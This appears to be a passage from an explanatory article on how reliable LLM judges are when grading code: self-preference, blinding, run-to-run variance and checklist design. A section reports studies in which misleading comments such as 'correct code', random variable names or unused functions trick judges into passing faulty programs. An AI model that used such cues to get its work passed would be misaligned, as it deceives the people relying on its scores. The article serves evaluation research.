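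Some measures would not reveal such a bias. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares models' verdicts on Java and Python code with test results, and uses the average difference between the two as its measure. False passes and false fails cancel out in that average, so a judge could wrongly pass its own broken programs, wrongly fail its own working ones, and still appear unbiased.

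Apparent self-preference can also have other causes. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, most judges gave their own unlabelled selections higher ratings. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

*Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) compared judges' favouritism towards their own model family with their ordinary inconsistency. Five models from different families extracted claims about how a programme works, and in what circumstances, from research texts. One judge from each family then scored the work of all five on a scale from 0 to 3. Before any adjustment for strictness, four of the five judges seemed to favour their own family.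 Judges differed in strictness by up to 0.43 points, and a lenient judge gives its own family high scores along with everyone else's. After adjusting for this, the favouritism of three judges was smaller than the variation in their scores when they rescored the same work. For the Claude and Codex judges, the researchers could not separate favouritism from that variation.

That study was about text, and its judges had cues to the author's identity, so it can't rule out the effect that Pombal and colleagues found in code. It does show that a raw difference between "own" and "other" scores is poor evidence of bias. The evidence from code suggests that self-preference is real for some judges and varies a lot between them.

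*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) investigates why a judge prefers its own work without being told which work that is. Each judge compared two answers to a reading question, one of which it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words in it with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and less likely to choose it. The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the rival answer. This increased self-preference, because without the difference in style the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

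Blinding cannot remove that kind of agreement. If a model writes `len(payers)` because it has confused payers with participants, the same model may well make the same mistake when it reads the line.

Mahbub and Feng also restyled Python solutions and checked that they still gave the same results on the available tests. Judges recognised their own code less often and became more accurate. Restyling would be risky for the splitter, because a model that rewrites the program might correct the division, and the splitter's own tests would pass either way. The judge would then grade a better program than the one the agent delivered.

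Using a judge from a different family is safer, and *DevBench* (2026) does this in addition to hiding the models' names. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of judges from five families on a test of instruction-following, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In the same test, judges were slightly more biased when they graded one item at a time than when they saw the whole list, so grading each item separately doesn't protect against self-preference.

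### Cues inside the file

A file can influence the judge even if it contains no clue to its real author. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took human-written programs in five languages from a programming contest site, half of them correct and half incorrect. They removed all comments and added one of six misleading cues, none of which changed what the program did. The judge had to decide whether each program was correct.

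The table shows the results for GPT-4o on Python programs, treating "the program is correct" as a single checklist item.

| Change to the file | False passes among incorrect programs | False fails among correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| A comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| A comment saying that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| A comment saying that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 20.4% |
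| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| One function that the program never uses | 32.8% | 22.3% |

The claim of expertise made little difference here, but the bare assertion that the code was correct raised false passes by 12 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 70B, it raised them from 16.5% to 41.9%. Comments about the wrong task lowered false passes only because they made the judge more likely to fail any program, including correct ones.

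Random variable names make code harder for people to read, but they made most judges more lenient. Padding code with unused functions can have a similar effect. Adding one had no consistent effect across judges, but adding six raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of false passes on Python from 36.5% to 55.1%.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. The "correct code" comment then raised false passes by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But false fails on unaltered correct programs rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, so writing tests first was not much of an improvement. All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may be harder to fool.

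A script can strip comments from a submission in seconds, which removes four of the six cues. It can't do much about odd names, and removing unused code safely takes more care.

### The cost of hiding context

The main objection to blinding is that it can remove information the judge needs. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, using 517 attempts at 13 programming problems by 15 participants, who could use any AI tools. Four judges estimated the chance that the contest's own system would accept each attempt, both with and without logs of the participant's conversations with AI tools. In this study, "blind" means judging without that context, since the judges never learned who the participants were in either condition.

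The results are ROC-AUC values. ROC-AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen accepted attempt higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

| Judge | No logs | First part of the participant's logs, on any problem | Logs about the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
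| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Logs about the same problem clearly helped Claude and GPT, but the change for the other two judges was too small to distinguish from chance. The logs may have helped by showing what the participant was trying to do. They may also have shown that the participant was struggling, which would help a judge predict failure without reading the code any better.

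The specification mattered more. In an earlier run, Amin and colleagues had given the judges only an identifier for each problem. Adding the full problem statement and the relevant logs raised ROC-AUC by 0.13 to 0.30. Three of the four judges also improved clearly with the statement but no logs. Evaluators should therefore make sure that a script for removing names doesn't also remove requirements or project files.

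Revealing the author is easier to justify when a developer has to decide how closely to check a single change. If an agent's code often breaks, the developer has good reason to check its next change more carefully. In a benchmark, revealing the author would be circular, because a model's reputation would raise or lower the scores that are supposed to test that reputation.

### Misreading and CoCoA

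A judge that knows nothing about the author can still misunderstand the code. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, describe a function that has to return the sum and product of a list of numbers. For an empty list, the sum should be 0 and the product 1. The code starts with those values, so it handles the empty list correctly, but an earlier grading method, CodeJudge, failed the code on the grounds that the product would be 0.

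Patel and colleagues blame such mistakes on asking the judge to work out what the code does and, at the same time, decide whether that is right. In their method, CoCoA, one model first reads the task and the code and describes the program's behaviour in plain language. A second model then compares that description with the task and gives a verdict. The second model never sees the code, so the code's layout and comments can't influence the verdict directly.

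The researchers tested CoCoA with three small models on sets of programs, half of which were correct. On C++ programs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 54.1% with an ordinary prompt and between 60.6% and 67.4% with CoCoA, depending on which of five levels of detail the description used. CoCoA also handled misleading comments better than the other methods.

The gains on harder problems are less convincing. On a set of competition problems, CoCoA raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 5.5 to 66.7 (out of 100), but accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 51.2%. When half of the programs are correct, a judge that passes every program gets an F1 of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%, so CoCoA changed GPT-4o-mini from failing almost every program to passing almost all of them.

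Patel and colleagues acknowledge that short descriptions lead to more false passes because they leave out small bugs, such as `<` in place of `<=`. Longer descriptions keep more detail but make the judge overcautious, so it fails more programs that are correct. The first model's description could easily leave out the splitter's fault. "Divides each bill equally among the group" sounds like a fair summary of the code, and the second model would pass the program on that basis. It could catch the fault only if the description said that the program divides each bill by the number of people who paid for something.

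Telling the first model what the task is raised F1 by up to about 10% in the researchers' tests, presumably because code is easier to follow when its purpose is clear. But a model that knows the friends want equal shares may also be more likely to describe the line as if it did what they wanted.

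## Why the same program gets different scores

The expense splitter may get different scores on Monday and Tuesday even if nobody has changed the code. The judge may answer differently the second time, or somebody may have changed the grading by switching to another judge, rewording the prompt or generating a new checklist. If the friends ask the same agent to write the splitter again, they will get a different program, which may deserve a different score. Repeating the same grading with the same judge measures only the variation in the judge's answers, which is often the smallest of the three.

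### The same judge asked again

An LLM usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt gets the same answer.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's most common verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because the verdicts on many questions hardly ever changed, while those on a few split almost evenly. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The two answers to each question were about equally good, which made the test hard. The order of the answers was also shuffled, so some of the variation may come from a preference for whichever answer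 came first.

An LLM judge's scores can vary even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suspects this happens because servers process many users' requests together. Depending on what else is in the batch, the computer may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Ayyagari did not test this explanation, but did run four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Their judge's scores for a single answer still had a standard deviation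 of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Checklist verdicts on code seem to be steadier than choices between two good answers. Gerek and colleagues judged 400 code changes five times each. Only 4.8% of the item verdicts varied, and 275 of the changes got the same score every time. The average standard deviation of a score was 0.020, though it was higher for changes with middling scores. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items, but it was grading written answers about code. The wording of the items also matters. Raghavendra and colleagues had a judge grade 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. The judge changed its verdict on 2% of the Claude items and 9% of the Qwen items.

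Newer or more thorough judges can be less repeatable. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had OpenAI models grade the programming homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only three. When Gerek and colleagues let their judge reason at medium effort before answering, the standard deviation rose from 0.020 to 0.030. The extra reasoning may still have made the verdicts more accurate on average.

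### How borderline items add up

Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the judge marks item *i* as met in any one run. If *q*ᵢ is 0 or 1, the verdict never changes, and if it is 0.5, the verdict is a coin flip. The variance of a single verdict is *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ), which is highest, at 0.25, for a coin flip. For a score *S* based on *n* equally weighted items, each verdict moves the score by 1/*n*, so:

Var(*S*) = Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) / *n*²

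This assumes the verdicts are independent, meaning that passing one item in a run does not affect how likely the judge is to pass another.

If the verdicts on six items of a 20-item checklist are coin flips and the other 14 never change, the variance of the score is 6 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.00375. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.061, or about 6 percentage points, so a 9-point difference between two runs would not be unusual. Averaging *R* independent runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of *R*, so four runs halve it to about 3 points, and it takes 16 runs to halve it again. If the only coin flip on the splitter's ten-item list is "handles several currencies", the standard deviation is 5 points, and the score jumps between two values 10 points apart.

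In practice, verdicts often depend on one another. A judge that grades the whole list in one answer may misread a function once and then get several items wrong. If the six coin flips in the example always landed the same way, the score could change by 30 points between runs, and the standard deviation would be 15 points instead of 6. Calculating the standard deviation from the total scores of several complete runs is therefore safer, because those totals reflect any such dependence.

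A few runs can also fail to reveal that an item is borderline. If the judge passes an item 90% of the time, five runs will all agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵).

The scoring rule can make small variations matter more. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes a stage only if every relevant item passes, so one changed verdict can change the result. If the splitter had to pass all ten items, an inconsistent verdict on the currencies item could determine whether it received full marks or none.

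A total score can stay stable while many of the individual results change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison at temperature zero with the same version of the judge. The total moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so they nearly cancelled out. A stable total is enough to compare the two models overall, but it doesn't show a developer who gets 0.90 twice which item to fix, because a different item may have failed each time.

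### Other judges and other wordings

Judges can differ consistently in how strict they are. Dalerci and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same 200 answers on each of several measures. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that of one judge grading the same answer repeatedly. When grading whether an answer stuck to its source text, GPT-4o Mini accepted a claim only if the source stated it explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted reasonable inferences. Repeating the grading would not settle that disagreement. The splitter's item "rejects rows without an amount" could cause a similar one if a strict judge requires an error message and a lenient judge accepts a program that silently skips the row.

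Current models also score the same work inconsistently. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) used graders including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Three scores from the same grader for the same final project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for only 12% of projects. Scores from different graders for the same work could differ by much more.

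The wording of the prompt also affects the result, even if the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt changed the preferred answer in five of 20 cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that minor changes, such as removing an instruction to give full marks by default, could move a judge's agreement with the correct labels by 1 to 5 percentage points. A larger format change had different effects on different combinations of models, so there is no general rule for which wording is best.

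Yorke also compared the usual prompt, which asks for reasoning before a verdict, with a shorter one that asks for the verdict alone. With the shorter prompt, 5.6% of outcomes changed on a second run, compared with 21.2% with the usual prompt. But 41.6% of outcomes differed between the two prompts, mostly because the judge declared many more ties with the shorter one. The shorter prompt also left out other instructions, including one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences. Someone choosing a prompt for repeatability would pick the shorter one, but its repeatability doesn't show whether its verdicts are any better.

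### New checklists and new submissions

Generating a new checklist can change a score much more than asking the judge again, and repeated judging on one checklist does not measure this variation. Gerek and colleagues had an agent write three separate checklists for each of 100 tasks. The average standard deviation was 0.081 between checklists, about four times the 0.020 for repeated judging on one checklist. The same code change typically scored about 0.11 higher or lower on one checklist than on another. The ranking of changes within a task also varied more between checklists than between repeated judgings. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests model-written checklists, results for Claude Opus 4.8 were mixed from one checklist to the next in 27 of 45 test environments.

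Coding agents vary from one attempt to the next too. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gave several models the same programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2 earned an average rating of 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third because it solved different problems each time. Kimi K2's rating stayed within 29 points. A benchmark that rates agents therefore needs several submissions from each one, since grading a single submission repeatedly doesn't measure this variation.

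### Two leaders three points apart

infina-pfa's comparison of Claude Code setups shows how these sources of variation can get mixed up. The project published new results in May 2026 at claude-tool-benchmark (2026). Eight setups produced three submissions each, and five judges each scored every submission once, out of 200 points. The table shows each judge's average score for the two highest-scoring setups and the two on which the judges disagreed most.

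| Setup | Published score | Opus | Grok | GLM | GPT | MiMo | Standard deviation of all 15 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claudekit | 184.3 | 184.3 | 191.0 | 186.0 | 174.3 | 196.0 | 10.8 |
| ecc | 181.4 | 182.7 | 191.3 | 187.3 | 167.0 | 190.3 | 12.0 |
| omc | 165.1 | 170.7 | 173.3 | 166.0 | 142.3 | 184.7 | 21.5 |
| gstack | 159.7 | 161.0 | 173.3 | 167.0 | 138.0 | 178.3 | 16.2 |

The published score, which counts Opus three times and GPT twice, puts claudekit 3 points ahead of ecc, but scores for each setup have a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points. Even if all 15 scores per setup were independent, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than claudekit's lead. The scores are not independent, because they come from only three submissions per setup. Two of the judges, Grok and GLM, scored ecc slightly higher, and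 most of claudekit's lead comes from GPT and MiMo. The 3-point lead is therefore not a good reason to choose claudekit over ecc.

GPT gave all eight setups their lowest scores. Since every judge scored every setup, this would not affect the ranking if GPT's scores were lower by the same amount for each one. But GPT scored omc 42 points lower than MiMo did, gstack 40 points lower, and claudekit only 22 points lower, so their scores also differ on how much better claudekit is than the others.

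The project splits the variation into a "between" part, for differences between judges, and a "within" part, which it misleadingly describes as a judge's own noise from trial to trial. The "within" figure is the standard deviation of one judge's scores for a setup's three submissions, averaged over the five judges. For omc it is 17.7 points. But a perfectly consistent judge would also produce a large figure if omc had delivered one good program and two poor ones. Separating judge noise from real differences in quality would require each judge to score the same submission more than once.

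In the project's earlier comparison of nine setups, in April, each judge scored every submission in three or five rounds, depending on the task. A setup's average score had a standard deviation of at most 5 points between rounds. Even so, adding a third round on two of the tasks was enough to swap first and second place. The three judges differed more from one another, typically by 30 to 65 points on a single submission in one of the tasks.

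The April intervals are also too narrow, as infina-pfa acknowledges, because they treat repeated scores for the same submission as scores for separate submissions. claude-tool-benchmark's *Nine Claude Code frameworks, three tasks, three judges* (2026) sensibly presents the top four as a statistical tie. claudekit came sixth overall in that run and first in May. The judges and the submissions both changed between the runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is due to claudekit itself.

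### Böckeler's repeated rankings

Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks ran into the same problem while testing whether coding agents write better programs with test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a failing test before each piece of code. In her experiment, described in *TDD inside the agent loop*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without being told which method had produced them.

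Böckeler ran three rounds of one task, which was to write a program that turns raw records into a text report. She wrote new TDD versions for each round but reused the same two programs written without TDD, one with 75 tests and the other with 107. Reusing them gives an unplanned check of whether the judge ranks unchanged code the same way each time.

| Round | Number of programs | Rank of the 75-test program | Rank of the 107-test program | Main remarks on the 75-test program |
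|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No correctness bugs, strongest error handling |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Clean design, thinner tests |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Crashes on `NaN` or `Infinity` instead of reporting an error |

`NaN` ("not a number") is a special value that some programs accept where a number should be. The judge ranked the 75-test program first and found "no correctness bugs" in the first round, but in a later round it ranked the same code third and reported a crash. If the crash is real, the judge missed it the first time.

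The reversed order is harder to explain. The judge wrote new criteria each time, and separate scores for design, code and tests appeared only from the second round. The rival programs changed too, and comparison with a new rival can reveal a previously unnoticed weakness. Böckeler's results also swap the two programs' labels after the first round, and whichever program was called NT1 finished ahead of NT2 in all three rounds. That may well be chance, and the judge may have seen different names, but a planned repeat would have kept the labels fixed or shuffled them many times.

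Submissions from the same agent can also vary widely. In the third round, two TDD programs written with the same prompt came first and last. Böckeler stresses that her sample is very small. She found no clear advantage for TDD, but this much variation could easily have hidden a modest advantage or disadvantage.

### What averaging cannot remove

The error in a score has a random part, which changes from run to run, and a systematic part, or *bias*, which every run shares. If the bias is *b* and the standard deviation of a single run is *σ*, the expected squared error of an average over *R* independent runs is:

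*b*² + *σ*²/*R*

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first. If a judge misses the splitter's faulty division 95% of the time, item 4's average score over many runs will be about 0.95, when the correct score is 0. A majority vote of three independent runs is even worse, because it passes the item with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99%.

A panel of different judges can help, provided that they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges graded about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

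*k*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The panel here is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten was worth about 3.5. Choosing judges from different model families or varying the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

With a fixed budget, it can still make sense to vary the judge and the prompt. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to plan this with *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how much each part of the grading contributes to the error. The example uses simulated scores for 120 language learners. If a score averages over *p* prompt wordings, *m* models and *r* runs of each combination, the error that affects the learners' ranking is:

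0.052/*p* + 0.154/*m* + 0.072/(*pm*) + 0.108/(*pmr*)

The four numbers are the variances due to wording, model, the combination of the two, and repeated runs.

| Wordings | Models | Runs of each combination | Calls per answer | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.079 |

Five runs with one model and one wording remove less than a quarter of the error, while four runs split between two models and two wordings remove more than 60%. The exact figures depend on values Kishore chose for the simulation, so a real project would have to measure its own. Kishore also made all the simulated models favour longer answers. This bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer, not in the repeatability figures or the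 overall agreement with human graders.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that marks every item as met is perfectly consistent but useless. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave the same scores both times. Its repeatability coefficient was 1.000, and would have been the same however good or bad the judge was.

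Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the consistency of LLM judges separately from their agreement with human graders. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average from nine human graders (0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen). The human graders agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.967), so vague standards are unlikely to explain the models' weak correlation. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

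These judges are far weaker than current ones, and they were grading output from GPT-2, an even older model. A stronger model can show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of grades agreed more closely with each other (a coefficient of 0.96 out of 1) than with the human grades.

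The only way to find such errors is to compare the verdicts with something outside the judge, such as human grades or the results of running the program. This comparison can also be used to correct a score for false passes. Repeated runs can still help find borderline items, which somebody can then rewrite or check by hand.

### A statistical model of the judges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has proposed a way to estimate several of these effects at once. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* gives a short introduction, and *Skewed Score* (2025) describes the method in full. It uses a *generalised linear model*, which predicts an outcome from a sum of separate effects. For checklist verdicts, such a model could look like this:

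log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = baseline + program + item + judge + own family

*P* is the probability that the judge marks the item as met. The program effect is higher for better programs, the item effect for easier items, and the judge effect for more lenient judges. The last effect applies only when a judge grades code from its own model family. The logarithm keeps *P* between 0 and 1 and makes leniency matter most for borderline items. A judge effect of 1 raises a 50% chance of passing to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

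AISI fits the model with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each effect and their probabilities. In the May comparison of Claude Code setups, this kind of analysis could estimate how much stricter GPT is than MiMo and how uncertain claudekit's lead is. With repeated scores for each submission, it could also separate judge noise from differences between submissions. But it can't show whether GPT is too strict or MiMo too lenient unless the data include human grades or another trusted reference. *Skewed Score* demonstrates the method on simulated data, and the code is freely available.

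### What to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the report states how many times each judge graded each submission and how many different submissions there were. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, a confidence interval for the share of verdicts that change, and results from more than one judge. Using more than one judge matters because, in Ayyagari's tests, 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for all the judges. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative prompts in advance, repeating each one, and reporting how many individual verdicts change and how much the total score changes.

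A report should give the judge's exact version, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kishore advises recording the version and date and keeping the raw answers. The report should also include the prompt, the temperature or reasoning setting, and the checklist, and state what any interval covers. An interval from repeated runs covers only the judge's own noise, not how the scores would differ with another judge or checklist.

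A report on the splitter might state that one named version of a judge graded one submission ten times on a fixed ten-item checklist. If "handles several currencies" passed in four runs and every other item passed in all ten, the mean score would be 0.94, with a 95% interval for repeated grading of about 0.90 to 0.98. The judge would have passed the faulty division in every run, so that error would not widen the interval.

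## What makes a checklist item objective

A writer can't try out every item on a panel of reviewers to see whether it is objective, but five questions catch most of the bad ones:

1. Does the item make only one claim?
2. Can the judge answer it with yes or no, and is yes always the better answer?
3. Does it name the evidence that settles it, such as a file, a function or the output for a certain input?
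4. Does it have a rule for partial work?
5. Does it avoid repeating another item?

"Has help text and tests" combines two claims, so a judge that finds help text but no tests could mark it either way. "Crashes on an empty file" has a clear answer, but the program would gain a point for crashing. "Rounds to cents" and "prints amounts with two decimals" are nearly the same item, so the program loses two points for one mistake.

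An item that looks clear can still be hard to score when the code meets only part of it. Suppose the splitter rejects rows with an empty amount but accepts rows with a dash in place of the number. If the writer adds "including rows with a dash" to the item, the splitter clearly fails it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, instead allows a third verdict, worth half a point, for a partly met item, but judges can still disagree about what counts as partly met.

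Items with an "if" are also risky. Nobody can grade "if the file has several currencies, the program converts them" from a run on a file that has only euros. The writer can avoid this by specifying a file that has both euros and dollars.

### From firm to soft

Some items leave much less room for judgement than others. The table goes from the firmest kind to the softest.

| Kind of item | Example for the splitter | How to settle it |
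|---|---|---|
| A fact that a script can read | The splitter's own tests finish without a failure | Let a script read the result |
| A fact found by inspection | The program writes each result to a file on disk | Find the line that writes the file |
| Behaviour on a named input | For Ana's dinner, the program prints that Ben owes Ana 30 euros | Run the program, or work through the code by hand |
| A judgement of quality | The help text is easy to follow | Read it and form an opinion |

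If an item names a specific input, a script can check the result once somebody runs the program. A judge that only reads the code has to work out the result itself and may make a mistake, but the named input still helps. The judge can grade "computes each person's share" just by finding a line that looks like a sensible division. The item about Ana's dinner requires it to put her numbers into that line, where it can see that the code divides 90 by one payer and gets 90 instead of 30.

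If a script can determine the answer to a checklist item, there is no reason to rely on the judge's verdict. In the May comparison of Claude Code setups, a script replaces the judges' scores on items with a fixed answer, such as whether the TypeScript compiler reports zero errors. It takes the answer from the file of automatic measurements and saves the judges' original scores so anyone can see what changed. The rule covers four of the 20 items for adding a feature and two of the 20 for fixing a bug or reorganising code, and the judges decide the rest.

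### Stable verdicts, unstable reasons

LLM judges can be bad at checking simple facts. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) had four models check whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Some instructions were checkable, such as a 200-word limit, while others concerned tone or style. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature zero. More than 99% of the verdicts agreed for both kinds of instruction.

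Shergadwala then grouped equivalent reasons given by the judges and measured what share of the runs fell into the largest group. The share was 19% for the 200-word limit, because a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. It was 96% for an instruction to include at least two project examples, which the judge could quote from the text. It ranged from 35% to 83% for tone and style.

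The 19% is less bad than it sounds, because counts of 185 and 192 are both under 200 and lead to the same verdict, which may well be right. The grouping also treated 155 and 156 as different reasons. But a judge that can't count reliably will give wrong verdicts on texts close to the limit, and a person who checks its reasons will find wrong numbers.

Scores on the checkable instructions also varied more than scores on tone. For the career statements, the standard deviation was about 1.4 percentage points for checkable instructions and 0.03 for tone and style. This doesn't make tone safer to grade, since the judges may just have said yes to nearly everything. Shergadwala raises that possibility but can't settle it, because the study measured consistency and not accuracy.

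An item can have one right answer and still be poorly suited to an LLM judge. Shergadwala recommends checking word counts, valid JSON and exact phrases with ordinary code, and using the judge only for questions that code can't answer. The study also offers some support for limiting each item to one claim. The smallest judge's repeated verdicts usually matched more than 98% of the time, but only 88.6% of the time on an instruction that combined several requirements for the first sentence.

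### Rewriting four vague items

Suppose someone extends the splitter's checklist to 20 items, including "handles errors well", "handles several currencies", "has good tests" and "is well organised".

The checklist item "handles errors well" doesn't specify which errors, or what the program should do about them. A better item specifies one error, such as a mistyped file name, and what should happen when it occurs. "Stops with an error" is too weak, because a Python program that crashes also stops with an error, after printing several lines of technical detail. "If the file does not exist, the program prints a single line that includes the file's name" is better, because a crash prints too many lines to pass. If other errors matter as much, they need their own items.

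"Handles several currencies" is vague because it leaves open whether the program must convert between them. The friends didn't ask for either design, so the item should accept both. Suppose Ana pays 100 euros for a room, Ben pays 100 yen for a bottle of water, and they share both. A program that ignores currencies treats the payments as equal and reports that Ana and Ben are even. A program that converts the yen, or keeps a separate debt for each currency, reports that Ben owes Ana about 50 euros. The new item is "for this file, the program prints that Ben owes Ana money".

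The item "has good tests" could mean many tests, fast tests or thorough ones. The friends mainly need tests that would catch a wrong share, so the item becomes "at least one test uses a file in which somebody shares a bill but paid for nothing", which is the simplest case to try. A judge can settle this by reading the tests. The splitter fails this item because everyone in its test file paid for something.

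"Is well organised" is the hardest of the four to make objective. One replacement is "the function that works out the shares does not read files or print anything". A reviewer can check that in seconds, and such a function is easier to test and reuse. But the new item covers much less than the old one, so a program can meet it and still be badly organised.

Suppose the verdicts on six of the 20 items, including these four, were coin flips, and the judge now gives the same verdict on the four rewritten items every time. The standard deviation of the score then falls from the roughly 6 percentage points calculated earlier to √(2 × 0.25)/20 = 0.035, or 3.5 points. Averaging three runs with the old list would give the same reduction, but it would triple the cost and leave the four items as vague as before. A rewrite doesn't always work, so it makes sense to grade a few submissions several times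 with each version of the list.

### Auditing and revising a checklist

The audit of OCTOBENCH, which has 7,098 items, or about 33 per task, shows how items go wrong in practice. Ding and colleagues had two people independently check whether each item in a sample had a clear yes-or-no answer, rested on something explicit in the task's materials, and avoided conflicting with or repeating another item. The earlier figure of more than 95% is the share of items that passed all three checks.

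The other items had familiar faults. Some combined several requirements or could be read in more than one way. Others included requirements that weren't in the materials, turned a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, or didn't make clear when they applied. A few were near duplicates. These faults were most common in items about tools and multi-step workflows. Items based on the system prompt, which states its rules explicitly, were among the most reliable. This suggests that a good specification makes it much easier to write a good checklist.

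A fault rate just under 5% is good for items that a model drafted, but the audit checked only the items, not the judges' verdicts on them. That rate could still mean one or two faulty items on an average list, which matters if a submission has to meet every item to get any credit.

Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones can reveal faults in a checklist that its writer missed. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used this method to revise a 21-item checklist in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. The checklist is used to assess whether papers that sort people into groups by how they change over time report their methods fully. Five models answered every item for 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the researchers compared the answers with those of human experts. Average agreement per item ranged from about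 10% to nearly 100%.

The LLMs and the experts agreed least, only 10% of the time, on whether a paper plots its results for each statistical model it tried. The LLMs often answered yes if they found one plot, while the experts required a plot for every model. Agreement of 10% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the LLMs were consistently applying a different rule rather than wavering between two answers.

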